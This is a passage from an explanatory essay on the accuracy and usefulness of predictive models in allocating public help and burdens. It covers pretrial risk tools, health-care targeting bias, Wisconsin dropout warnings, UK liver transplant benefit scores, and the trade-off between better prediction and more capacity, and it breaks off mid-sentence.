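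The best predictions of the sequence and timing of events have therefore become more accurate, but there is little sign of improvement in predicting whether a given thing will happen to a given person. These tests don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 could do, because Cantrell and colleagues tested no language models, the Dutch contest took place in 2024, and LifeSentence uses a fairly small model.

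A stronger model could reduce learning error, but it could reduce irreducible error only by using information that earlier models lacked. Language models may help because they can read text that nobody had turned into variables. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* is an example that uses essays by people born in Britain in 1958. Caseworkers' notes might hold similar information about the people an agency serves, but they could not include a death that happens after the prediction is made.

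### How accurate are criminal risk tools?

Courts have used risk scores long enough for the scores to have been tested many times. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) brings together the main reviews. Six tools for deciding whether to release people before trial had AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73. Even at 0.73, if you compare a person who had the predicted outcome with one who didn't, the tool ranks the two in the wrong order 27% of the time.

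AUCs for nine tools used in sentencing ranged from 0.42, which is worse than tossing a coin, to 0.82. In studies with more than 500 people, the range narrowed to 0.57 to 0.75, so small samples probably explain the extremes. An older analysis of 68 studies found average AUCs of 0.66 for offending in general, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending.

These tools clearly contain information about risk. But very few studies report whether they are well calibrated, and an AUC can't show whether they are. If a tool doubled every risk it reported, its AUC would stay the same.

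Most tools for assessing criminal risk add up points for a few facts such as age and past convictions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Studies disagree on whether machine learning would predict crime better, perhaps because it has so few facts to work with.

COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, is best known for a dispute about its fairness, but its accuracy has also drawn criticism. According to Wang and colleagues, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and that a linear model with two variables was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which had access to 137.

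The result is a stronger argument against buying a complicated product than against prediction itself. If two variables predict as well, a court can use a formula that everyone can read. The experiment also does not establish whether COMPAS predicts better than judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that such experiments simplify the information that real judges face, which includes useful details missing from the file and distractions such as a defendant's demeanour.

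### Why accuracy falls on deployment

In 2017 the American health software company Epic released a model to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. According to Wang and colleagues, a 2021 study found an AUC of only 0.63, and Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version. If scores for patients with and without sepsis follow bell curves of equal width, a model that flags a tenth of the patients without sepsis catches about 46% of those with it when the AUC is 0.80, and about 21% when the AUC is 0.63.

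The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a pretrial tool that uses age and criminal history to rate the risks of missing court and of a new arrest, each on a scale from 1 to 6, and to flag the risk of violence (*Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL*, 2025). Its developers analysed nearly 750,000 cases from about 300 jurisdictions, hoping to build a tool that would work everywhere. In their data, 7% of people rated at the highest risk of violence were re-arrested for a violent crime before trial.

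In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, the rate for flagged people was about 1%, less than a tenth of the developers' figure. This estimate comes from The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray*, which analysed court data on people released between October 2017 and December 2018. Wang and colleagues describe the gap as a tenfold difference in base rates, but the comparison covers only flagged people. It also leaves out people whom judges kept in jail, some of whom might have been more dangerous.

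These two failures need different remedies. In Cook County, flagged people were re-arrested for violence at about twice the rate of unflagged people (1% against 0.5%), so the flag was of some use for ranking people by risk, even though the level of risk was badly wrong. A court can correct the level by recalculating the risks from local cases. That wouldn't fix Epic's model, which ranked patients poorly, because recalculating the risks would leave them in the same order.

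A model's predictions can also go wrong when it stays in one place. Studies have found that text-message reminders can cut missed court dates by as much as 25%, so a tool trained before a court introduced them will overstate the risk that people will miss court. Past treatment can also distort predictions. One hospital model predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to need readmission, because doctors had often put them in intensive care, which lowered their risk. A hospital that gave these patients less care because of the model would have taken away the treatment that kept their risk low.

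Arnold Ventures, the organisation behind the PSA, told The Appeal that courts can consider local factors when they decide what to do at each risk level. They can do so only if they know their local rates, and Matthew DeMichele, who led a study of the tool in Kentucky, doubted that many judges knew them.

### The threshold rule

How likely an outcome must be before a deployer should act depends on how harmful each kind of error would be. Let p be the predicted probability of the outcome, c_FP the harm from a false positive and c_FN the harm from a false negative.

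If the deployer acts, it makes an error with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of error is (1 − p) × c_FP. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × c_FN. Acting is better when

(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN

and solving for p gives

p > c_FP ÷ (c_FP + c_FN)

The threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and 10% if a false negative is nine times as bad as a false positive.

Help with the rent in Los Angeles costs about $12,000 per household. If losing a home does $72,000 worth of harm and the help always prevents it, a false positive wastes $12,000. A false negative costs $60,000, because the county suffers $72,000 of harm but saves $12,000 on help. The threshold is therefore 12 ÷ (12 + 60), or about 17%. People on the county's list have an average risk of about 25%, so helping them is worthwhile. Helping everyone eligible is not, because their average risk is 7%.

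That answer depends heavily on the assumption that the help works. If the help prevented only half the cases, the threshold would double to 33%, and the average person on the list would fall below it. A shortage of places also raises the threshold, because a wasted place deprives whoever would otherwise have had it. In practice, a programme with 700 places stops admitting people when the places run out, even if many people above the threshold are still waiting.

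For a burden, the rule is more revealing when used in reverse. A court that detains people with a risk of p is acting as though a false negative were at least (1 − p) ÷ p times as bad as a false positive. The table applies this formula to the violent re-arrest rates that The Appeal collected, assuming everyone in a group has the group's average risk.

| Group | Violent re-arrest rate | How many times worse a missed case must be than a needless detention |
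|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, highest risk category | 14% | 6 |
| PSA developers' data, highest violence score | 7% | 13 |
| Kentucky, flagged for violence | 3% | 32 |
| Cook County, flagged for violence | 1% | 99 |

Someone could reasonably accept the first ratio and reject the last, although all four rows come from the same tool. The places differ in whom they release, which may explain part of the variation in the ratios. A judge who sees only the flag can't tell which ratio applies. Kentucky made this harder by using training materials that described flagged people as 17 times as likely to commit violence. The court system called that figure a mistake when reporters asked about it.

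Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that choosing a threshold is a normative matter. The formula requires a judgment about how bad it is to jail someone needlessly, which data on re-arrests cannot determine. The law professor Sandra Mayson argues that if a 3% risk of violence would not justify locking up a person who faces no charge, it should not justify detaining a defendant either. Her principle rules out setting c_FP lower for defendants merely because the police have arrested them.

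### Why most flags are wrong when the outcome is rare

A tool with an AUC of about 0.70, which is typical for criminal justice, might at one cut-off flag 65% of people who will have the outcome and 35% of those who won't. If half of 10,000 defendants will have the outcome, the tool would flag 3,250 who will and 1,750 who won't, so 65% of its flags would be right.

Now suppose that only 1% of the 10,000 will commit a violent crime. The tool flags 65 of those 100 people, but it also flags 3,465 of the other 9,900, so fewer than 2% of its flags are right. It ranks people exactly as well as before, but a larger share of its flags are wrong because it flags 35% of the people who won't commit a violent crime, and there are now 99 of them for every person who will.

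Raising the cut-off helps only a little. If the tool flags just one defendant in 20, and scores follow the bell curves described earlier, about 3.6% of the people it flags will commit a violent crime, and it will miss more than 80% of those who do. Serious violence before trial is rare, so a tool would need to be far more accurate than any in the reviews for most of its flags to be right.

For a cheap benefit, that may not matter. If a text message costs a cent and a missed hearing costs hundreds of dollars, it makes sense to remind someone with a 2% risk of missing court. It also makes sense to remind nearly everyone else, so the court doesn't need a model. A prediction is useful only when some people's risks are above the threshold for acting and others' are below it.

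### The yardstick is the procedure being replaced

No single accuracy figure can show that a tool is good enough, because neither an AUC nor a percentage of correct predictions accounts for how much harm false positives and false negatives do. An AUC also leaves out the base rate and the number of places available. Wang and colleagues quote researchers who reported AUCs of 0.68 to 0.81 for the hiring company HireVue and wrote that values above 0.60 suggest a model can distinguish two classes "fairly well". An AUC in that range might justify using a score to decide which applications a recruiter reads first, but it isn't enough to decide whether to reject someone unread.

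A deployer has to compare the tool with the decision method it would replace, keeping the number of places or detentions the same. Judges make errors too, so a tool with an AUC of 0.70 may still improve on them. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate that replacing judges' bail decisions with a model's could cut detention by 40% without increasing crime, although the estimate relies on inferring how detained people would have behaved if released. But a tool that predicts better than chance may still predict worse than the officials it replaces, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed results in comparisons of tools and humans.

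The comparison should also include simpler options, such as using a short formula, asking a direct question or helping whole neighbourhoods. Jacobsen and Kohli (2026), in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, show mathematically that helping whole neighbourhoods can do more good than picking individuals when individual need is hard to predict, the budget is small and inequality is high. Their model assumes that aid raises everyone's welfare by the same amount, up to a maximum, so the result justifies testing neighbourhood aid but is not a general rule.

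The alternative to using a model is different for benefits and burdens. If a programme will fill its 500 places anyway, even a weak model gets more of them to people at risk, as long as it beats a lottery. A court doesn't have to detain a fixed number of people, so it must compare the model's selections with releasing those people, as well as with the judge's decisions. A model that is better than the judge at choosing whom to detain may still select people whose risk is too low to justify detention.

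## Does the model predict what the decision needs to know?

A very accurate model can still lead officials to help the wrong people. The outcome it predicts may be a poor stand-in for what the deployer cares about. The model may identify the people most likely to come to harm when the deployer needs to find those whom help would save. Officials who act on the predictions may also change the outcomes the model learned to predict.

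### Spending as a stand-in for illness

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. Outsiders rarely see how these tools work, but the researchers had the software's inputs and scores and the patients' later health records.

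They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used one year's insurance claims, without the patient's race, to predict the next year's medical spending. Spending was the target variable, and it stood in for the construct, the need for care. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

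Among patients at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same scores. Yet the software predicted spending about equally well for both groups, so a deployer that checked the predictions only against spending would have found little wrong. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care for Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and care for white patients $34,059.

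These results are consistent because insurers and patients spent about $1,801 less a year on care for Black patients than for white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including poor transport, jobs that make it hard to see a doctor, distrust of the health system and prejudice among doctors. The more accurately a model predicts spending, the more closely it reproduces this gap.

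To estimate how many places were at stake, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatic places rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model would probably raise it by much less, because the simulation used the patients' actual conditions, which a hospital can't know in advance.

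In a second, more realistic test, the researchers trained three models that differed only in their target variable. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Target variable | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share of the group who are Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
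| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from spending to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but the model then missed some of the most expensive patients. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health with spending, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

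Total spending was a questionable target for prediction, even for a health system that only wanted to save money. These programmes work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. The choice was still understandable, because part of the programme's purpose is to save money, insurers already record spending, and an actuarial review of ten leading tools judged them by how well they predicted it.

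The number of chronic conditions is a stand-in too. Doctors can record a condition only if they see the patient, so the count probably understates illness among people who get less care. The hospital could compare the scores with blood tests and blood pressure readings, but many deployers have nothing similar. A court that uses re-arrest as a stand-in for crime has no record of unreported crimes, and police find more crime among the groups they watch most closely. Hiring models often predict supervisors' ratings, which may reflect the supervisors' prejudices.

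### When the person at highest risk gains least

Even with a better target, the health programme would still rely on the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems make this assumption because it turns a hard causal question into a prediction problem. Deciding who should get extra care requires knowing the treatment effect, which is the difference that the care makes to a person's outcome.

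Suppose a county can help one of three households with rent. Household A owes a year's rent and has lost its only income. Household B missed a month's rent because of a car repair, and household C is slightly short on rent.

| Household | Risk of losing the home without help | Risk with help | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 86% | 4 points |
| B | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| C | 15% | 5% | 10 points |

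A perfect risk score puts household A first. But if the county helped 100 households like A, only about 4 would keep a home they would otherwise have lost, compared with 30 of 100 households like B. Even helping households like C would prevent more homelessness than helping households like A.

The numbers are invented, but something like this can happen whenever the people in most danger have problems too big for the help on offer. Ranking by risk works well if, for instance, help halves everyone's risk, because those at highest risk then gain most and the two rankings are the same. Los Angeles doesn't yet know which pattern applies to its programme. Its randomised trial could help the city find out if it is large enough to compare households with high and low scores.

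### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

In 2012, Wisconsin began predicting whether each public school pupil in grades 5 to 8 would finish high school on time. Its Dropout Early Warning System uses more than 40 facts, including test scores, family income, race and school size, to label each pupil as low, moderate or high risk. Counsellors mainly use the labels to decide which new high school pupils to look at first. The state recommends starting with the high-risk group, but the help pupils then get, such as tutoring or counselling, varies between schools.

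*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the predictions with what happened to about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those at high risk. The AUC was 0.80, higher than for any pretrial tool in the reviews described earlier.

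The predicted chances of graduating were much too low, especially for white pupils. Among pupils whose actual chance was 80%, the model predicted about 35% for white pupils and about 60% for others. A school that started with the pupils who had the lowest predictions would therefore reach white pupils before equally at-risk pupils of other races.

To find out whether the labels helped anyone, the researchers couldn't simply compare high-risk pupils with the rest, who were more likely to graduate anyway. They used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. Pupils get the high-risk label if their predicted chance of graduating, plus a small margin of error, is below 78.5%. A pupil at 78.4% is practically the same as one at 78.6%, except that the first gets the high-risk label and the second gets the moderate one. So

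effect of the label = graduation rate just below the cut-off − graduation rate just above it

The high-risk label raised graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. The moderate-risk label raised it by an estimated 2.2 points compared with the low-risk label, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. Both intervals include zero, so either label may have had no effect. They also include a gain of five points, which would be large, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The study measures the effect only near the cut-offs, so pupils in much greater danger of dropping out may have gained more or less.

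Other evidence on warning systems is not much more encouraging. In a randomised trial in 73 schools in the Midwest, a warning system slightly reduced chronic absence after a year but had no detectable effect on the other outcomes measured. A Georgia State University programme that used data to guide its advice to students did better, raising graduation by 7 points in a six-year randomised trial, according to Liu and colleagues. One difference is that the Georgia programme gave students the advice itself, whereas Wisconsin gave schools a label and left them to find the help.

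Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin didn't need individual scores. Its school districts are so segregated by income and race that once you know a pupil's school and district, the pupil's own test scores and background add little to the prediction. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. The researchers calculate that choosing pupils by school and district alone would have raised graduation at least as much as the individual scores did. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach was also "much more actionable", since a state can send money or training to a struggling school.

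Perdomo and colleagues assume that help works equally well for every pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate. If tutoring does most for pupils with particular difficulties, a school would still need to know which pupils have them. They also warn against applying the result to places with different patterns of segregation, such as New York City.

### Scoring what the decision would change

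Another solution is to estimate the effect of the decision directly. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for doing this and applies it to judges deciding whether to release a defendant or demand cash bail. It divides defendants into four groups.

| Group | Re-arrested if released? | Re-arrested if the judge demands bail? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
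| Backlash | No | Yes |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |

A risk score estimates the chance of re-arrest after release, so it can't distinguish "preventable" defendants, whose re-arrest bail would prevent, from "hopeless" ones, who would be re-arrested with or without bail. In a third group, "backlash" defendants, bail causes a re-arrest. For example, a defendant who can't pay might lose a job while in jail and then turn to theft.

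In a simple version of the framework, let r₀ be the chance of re-arrest after release and r₁ the chance after a demand for bail. Let c be the cost of demanding bail, including the harm to the defendant, on a scale where a re-arrest after release costs 1. Let k be the cost of a re-arrest after bail on the same scale. Demanding bail is then better when

r₀ > c + k × r₁

If k is zero, this becomes r₀ > c, which is the rule for a risk score. A court that relies on risk alone therefore acts as though a crime committed after bail does not matter. If a crime is equally bad in both cases, k is 1, and bail is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by more than c.

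Suppose two defendants each have a 40% risk of re-arrest if released without bail, and c is 0.15. Bail would reduce the first defendant's risk to 15% and the second's to 35%. The risk rule recommends bail for both. If k is 1, the court should demand bail only from the first defendant, whose risk would fall by 25 percentage points, and release the second without bail, because bail would reduce that risk by only 5.

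The full framework also lets a court account for regret, such as the regret of demanding bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway. Decision-makers set the costs and regrets. When Imai and colleagues applied the framework to a trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, changing these values changed whether judges made better decisions with the tool or without it. When the outcome considered was missed court dates, the triage framework recommended much less cash bail than the risk rule did under some values.

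A court can check a risk prediction by releasing someone and waiting, but it can never confirm that a particular person was in the preventable group, because nobody sees both outcomes for the same defendant. It can only estimate r₀ and r₁ by comparing similar defendants whom judges treated differently. Utah was a good place to try this because judges there made the first decision from files, without a hearing. The researchers had the same files, including the police officer's account of the arrest, so they could adjust for what the judges had read. The adjustment still relies on a language model to capture everything relevant in the officer's account. Imai and colleagues present a framework and have not built a triage score for courts to use.

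Officials may also be reluctant to follow such scores. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study in which caseworkers largely ignored a tool that recommended a programme for each jobseeker based on estimated treatment effects.

### Need and benefit are rival aims

A benefit score raises fairness objections of its own, so it isn't simply a corrected risk score. Ranking by benefit sends the rent money to household B, and household A could reasonably object that it is in the most danger and comes last because its problems are the hardest to solve. The ranking can also reward existing advantages. If help with the rent works best for people with savings or supportive relatives, a benefit score will move money away from people who have neither.

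The reply is that for every 100 households like A that the county helps instead of households like B, about 26 more families lose their homes. A county could compromise by giving extra weight to households in the most danger, but A would come first only if preventing its homelessness counted more than 7.5 times as much as preventing B's (30 ÷ 4).

A trial can estimate the 30 and the 4, but somebody has to choose the weight. Choosing a weight of 1, which ranks households purely by benefit, is as much a moral choice as ranking by need. Frontline staff may not accept either ranking as it stands, and child-protection workers in trials of risk scores also considered other factors besides risk. Household A's small benefit also depends on the help available. The household might gain far more from a subsidised flat than from a few months' rent, so a low benefit score can be a reason to offer different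 help.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Suppose an employment office predicts that 100 jobseekers each have a 30% chance of finding work within a year, so it gives the available training places to people with better prospects. Thirty of the 100 find work, and the prediction looks perfectly calibrated. But if training would have raised their chances to 50%, the office's decision kept 20 people out of work. The prediction was partly self-fulfilling, and checking its accuracy would not reveal this because nobody in the group received training.

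The hospital model described earlier, which rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk, could have caused the opposite problem. If doctors had relied on it and withheld intensive care from these patients, they would have made its prediction false. The hospital would eventually have seen the error in its data, but only after patients had been harmed.

A prediction can also turn out wrong because the help it prompted worked. If a school helps a pupil labelled high-risk and she then graduates, she counts as a false positive, so a warning system that works well will look less accurate than one that nobody uses. But this can't account for much of the gap between Wisconsin's predictions and actual graduation rates. White pupils with a predicted graduation chance of around 35% graduated about 80% of the time, a gap of 45 percentage points, and the label's estimated effect was only about 5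 points.

Retraining a model on newer data can make it worse at identifying who needs help. Wisconsin trains new models each year on the five most recent groups of pupils whose outcomes it knows. Over time, more of these pupils will have received help because of an earlier prediction. If the help worked, a new model may rate similar pupils as low-risk, and schools may stop helping them.

Deployers can reduce these problems by recording who gets help and by leaving some of the allocation to chance. Los Angeles draws names from its list at random, so it can see what happens to similar people it never phoned. Without a random draw, researchers have to look for indirect evidence. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, ran several checks that the care programme had not improved patients' health enough to distort their comparison.

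### Gaming a life-years score

People can also change the facts that go into a score. The rejected US kidney formula described earlier ranked patients by this difference:

years gained = expected years with a transplant − expected years without one

A patient who can expect to live 6 years on dialysis and 12 with a new kidney would gain 6 years from a transplant. If he neglects his health and the estimates fall to 4 and 11, his gain rises to 7 years and he moves up a list ranked by years gained. Patients gain priority by becoming sicker whenever their life expectancy without a transplant falls by more than their life expectancy with one.

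Few patients would knowingly take that gamble. A more realistic worry is that clinics competing for organs might choose tests, treatments or ways of recording symptoms that make their patients' prospects on dialysis look worse. Because the formula never came into use, nobody knows how much of this would have happened. A scheme can prevent gaming by relying on facts that nobody can change, such as age, but then patients can do nothing to improve their position.

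### Britain's liver transplant score

The United Kingdom did adopt a benefit score for livers. Until 2018, it divided donated livers among transplant centres by region, and each centre ranked its own patients by need. In 2014, an expert group had recommended that the country consider offering livers by transplant benefit instead. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, defines this as a patient's expected survival with a particular donated liver minus expected survival without a transplant. The current scheme matches livers with patients across the country, and it aims to add years of life and reduce deaths on the waiting list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*.

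The score avoids several of the problems above. Survival is much closer to the purpose of a transplant than spending is to the need for care. The score also estimates the difference that a particular liver would make, and officials monitor the results. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years. Patients survived longer after joining the list, and survival after a transplant did not worsen. However, the study compared results before and after the country adopted the score, and the country began sharing livers nationally at the same time, so the improvement may not all be due to the score.

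Younger patients nevertheless complained that they were waiting too long. This benefit score can disadvantage them partly because it counts survival only over the next five years. Suppose a 30-year-old would live for 4 of those years without a transplant and 4.8 with one, while a 65-year-old would live for 1 year without and 4 with. By this measure, the older patient gains 3 years and the younger one only 0.8, even if the transplant would give the younger one decades of extra life.

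The older patient has a strong claim too, since he will probably die soon without a liver. If the score counted survival over a whole lifetime, it would favour younger patients and could leave older ones to die on the waiting list. Predicting survival more accurately can't settle whether counting a whole lifetime is fairer.

Many of the complaints came from people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a disease of the bile ducts that doctors typically diagnose in people's twenties or thirties. In its statement *NLOS*, the patients' charity PSC Support quotes patients who described their time on the list as "years lost". The charity also objects that the risk of death leaves out much of what makes people need a transplant, such as their symptoms and quality of life. Even survival, then, is an incomplete measure of need. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025),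 patients asked for a review of how the score weights age and for independent experts to check the calculation.

NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022. In May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital, although this had been a statistically significant predictor. Whatever the reason for that change, hospitals could manipulate a score that counts admissions, because they decide whom to admit.

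A formal review has since recommended a much larger redesign. According to PSC Support's response to a draft in September 2025, the review linked PSC patients' long waits to the weighting of age and recommended that a revised scheme not use age as an unadjusted variable. It also proposed a score based on need, including quality of life, with a public calculator and an appeals process. That would move the scheme away from ranking patients purely by benefit. But the review acknowledged that few validated measures of quality of life exist for this purpose, so the new target may be harder to predict than survival.

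NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin*, which appears to date from late 2025, announced that the review was complete and that implementation would follow. PSC Support is worried about delays, because some changes that officials had already agreed had gone unimplemented for more than five years. In the meantime, it wants transplant centres to keep their power to choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. Some doctors have used that power to help PSC patients who would have waited longer under the score.

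## When is better prediction worth more than extra places?

An agency that misses people in need can pay for a better model or for more places. Both appear in the formula from the first section:

recall = precision × capacity ÷ base rate

A better model raises precision, while extra places raise capacity but lower precision somewhat, because they go to people with lower scores than those the agency has already picked. Which option is the better use of money depends on what each costs, how good the model already is, and what happens to the people it wrongly selects.

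### The prediction-access ratio

Perdomo (2024), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, proposed comparing the two options with a single number:

prediction-access ratio = gain from more capacity ÷ gain from better prediction

If the ratio is 3, a step up in capacity does three times as much good as a step up in prediction. The agency should expand capacity as long as that step costs less than three times as much as the step in prediction.

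Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, apply the ratio to agencies that look for the people in most need, such as an employment office that wants to find the jobseekers who will be out of work longest. Their model has three quantities. The share of people the agency can screen, for instance by interviewing them, is α. The share who count as worst-off is β. R² measures how much of the variation in outcomes the model explains. The value of the system, V, is its recall, the share of the worst-off whom the agency screens. If outcomes and prediction errors follow bell curves,

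V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); √R²) ÷ β

Here Φ⁻¹(α) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share α of the population below it. Φ₂ is the chance that a person's predicted and actual outcomes, which have correlation √R², both fall below their cut-offs.

Suppose an office has 10,000 jobseekers and counts 2,000 of them as the worst-off. It can screen 2,000 people, and its model has an R² of 0.25. The table compares doubling its capacity with raising R² by 0.2.

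| | People screened | Worst-off people found | Share of worst-off found | People screened needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2,000 | 872 | 44% | 1,128 |
| Capacity raised from 20% to 40% | 4,000 | 1,380 | 69% | 2,620 |
| R² raised from 0.25 to 0.45 | 2,000 | 1,087 | 54% | 913 |

The extra capacity finds 508 more people and the better model finds 215 more, so the ratio is about 2.4.

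Both steps are 0.2, but the extra screenings would double the office's workload, while the better model may be impossible at any price, since the best entries in the Fragile Families Challenge only reached an R² of about 0.2. It is more useful to compare the model with the number of extra screenings that would do as much good. That number is about 750, because the first extra people the office screens are the most likely of those left to be worst-off. If a screening costs $50, the office should buy the better model only if it costs less than about $37,500.

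### Why the first and last improvements matter most

The value of a better model depends heavily on the starting point. For the same office, with capacity for 2,000 people, the formula gives these results for much smaller steps.

| R² at the start | Extra people found if R² rises by 0.01 | Extra people found if capacity rises by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random selection) | 81 | 20 |
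| 0.25 | 11 | 31 |
| 0.99 | 112 | 41 |

The first improvement is valuable because ranking people well depends on the correlation, √R². Raising R² from 0 to 0.01 raises the correlation from 0 to 0.1, while raising it from 0.25 to 0.26 raises the correlation only from 0.50 to 0.51. When a model is almost perfect, the people it still misclassifies are very close to the cut-off, and a small improvement puts many of them on the right side.

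Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that the marginal gain from raising R² grows without limit as R² approaches 0, and also as it approaches 1 if capacity exactly matches the size of the worst-off group. They therefore call prediction a "first and last-mile effort". Between these extremes, extra capacity usually helps more. A small increase in capacity helps at least as much as an equal increase in R² when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the worst-off are between 3% and 50% of the population, and the agency can screen no more people than there are worst-off. If the agency can screen only a tiny fraction of the worst-off, the gain from extra capacity becomes many times the gain from better prediction.

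Perdomo's earlier theorem has a different goal, which is to maximise a programme's total benefit. It assumes that the model predicts how much each person would gain, which is hard to do, as the previous section showed. For programmes that can serve fewer than 5% of people, the ratio is roughly γ ÷ α, where α is the share of people the programme can serve and γ is the square root of R², the share of the variation in benefits that the model explains. If a programme has places for 1% of people and the model explains 4% of the variation, the ratio is roughly 0.2 ÷ 0.01 = 20.

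That figure is less dramatic than it looks, because a one-point step in capacity doubles this programme, while a one-point step in γ raises R² only from 4% to 4.4%. Adding 10% more places does about as much good as raising γ by 10% if the average benefit is small compared with how much benefits vary. If nearly everyone would gain about the same amount, extra places matter far more than better prediction, and a lottery would do almost as well as a model.

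### German jobseekers

To test the theory on real people, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues used German administrative records on 274,515 jobseekers and 553,980 spells of unemployment that began between 2010 and 2015. They trained a model on spells that began in 2010 and 2011 to predict how long a new jobseeker would be out of work, and tested it on spells that began in 2015. They left a gap between the training and test years because an employment office would also have to wait to learn how long its training cases lasted. The model's R² was 0.15.

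About 15% of the spells lasted more than a year, which is Germany's legal definition of long-term unemployment. Screening the tenth of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells would catch 28% of them, and screening a quarter would catch 56%. To catch three quarters of these cases, the office would have to screen about 40% of jobseekers.

The researchers then compared adding ten percentage points of capacity with raising R² by 0.1. When the office started with the trained model, extra capacity usually did more good, especially if the office could screen only a few people. When it started by choosing people at random, better prediction did more good once the office could screen at least a tenth of them. The results support starting with a basic model, then spending money on caseworkers before trying to perfect the model.

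A basic model can be as simple as a decision tree with four levels, which fits on a sheet of paper. Using one lowered the share of cases found by only 1% to 8%, depending on capacity. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) later studied a larger German dataset. They found that most of the gain from prediction came from records of jobseekers' past dealings with the employment agency, and that other records added little. The researchers did not test questionnaires, which might add more, as questionnaires did in the Dutch contest to predict births.

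The German study has two weaknesses. It simulated better prediction by shrinking all the model's errors by the same proportion, whereas a real improvement might make predictions more accurate for only some jobseekers. It also measured only how many people the office would find, not whether finding them helped. Wisconsin could not tell whether its dropout warnings helped students either, because the state did not systematically record how schools responded to them, according to Liu and colleagues.

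### When a false positive does harm

The calculations above also assume that screening someone needlessly does no harm. That is reasonable for a friendly call from a caseworker, which wastes little more than the caseworker's time, but not for a fraud investigation or a child-protection visit.

In the example with 10,000 jobseekers, doubling capacity finds 508 more worst-off people but needlessly screens 1,492 more people. The better model finds 215 more and needlessly screens 215 fewer. Let h be the harm of one needless screening, on a scale where finding one worst-off person does 1 unit of good. The net gains are

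more capacity: 508 − 1,492h

better prediction: 215 + 215h

The better model does more good than expanding capacity if h is more than about 0.17. If h is more than about 0.34, expanding capacity does more harm than good, even if it costs nothing. Only about a quarter of the extra screenings find a serious case. Someone who would accept investigating innocent families for fraud only if at least one in three investigations caught a serious case should therefore be wary of this expansion.

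Perdomo limits his results to goods that benefit most people. Extra capacity for burdens such as pretrial detention is not an improvement in itself.

### How the definition of success changes the answer

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues' 2026 paper adds actual costs, using a simulated anti-poverty programme in Ethiopia. Such programmes often send staff to ask households a short list of questions, and a model uses the answers to estimate how poor each household is. A survey typically costs about $13 per household, and the simulated programme gives each selected household $100 (both adjusted for local prices). The simulation uses 2015 data on 4,694 households, from a time when about a third of households were below the international poverty line.

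In one study, a typical programme has data on 20% of households and enough money to help 5%. If the goal is to reach as many poor households as possible, helping another 1% of households does much more good than collecting data on another 1%. But it also costs nearly eight times as much. The extra benefit roughly matches the extra cost, so the programme is already dividing its budget about right.

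The result changes if success takes account of how poor each household is. The researchers used a standard formula from development economics:

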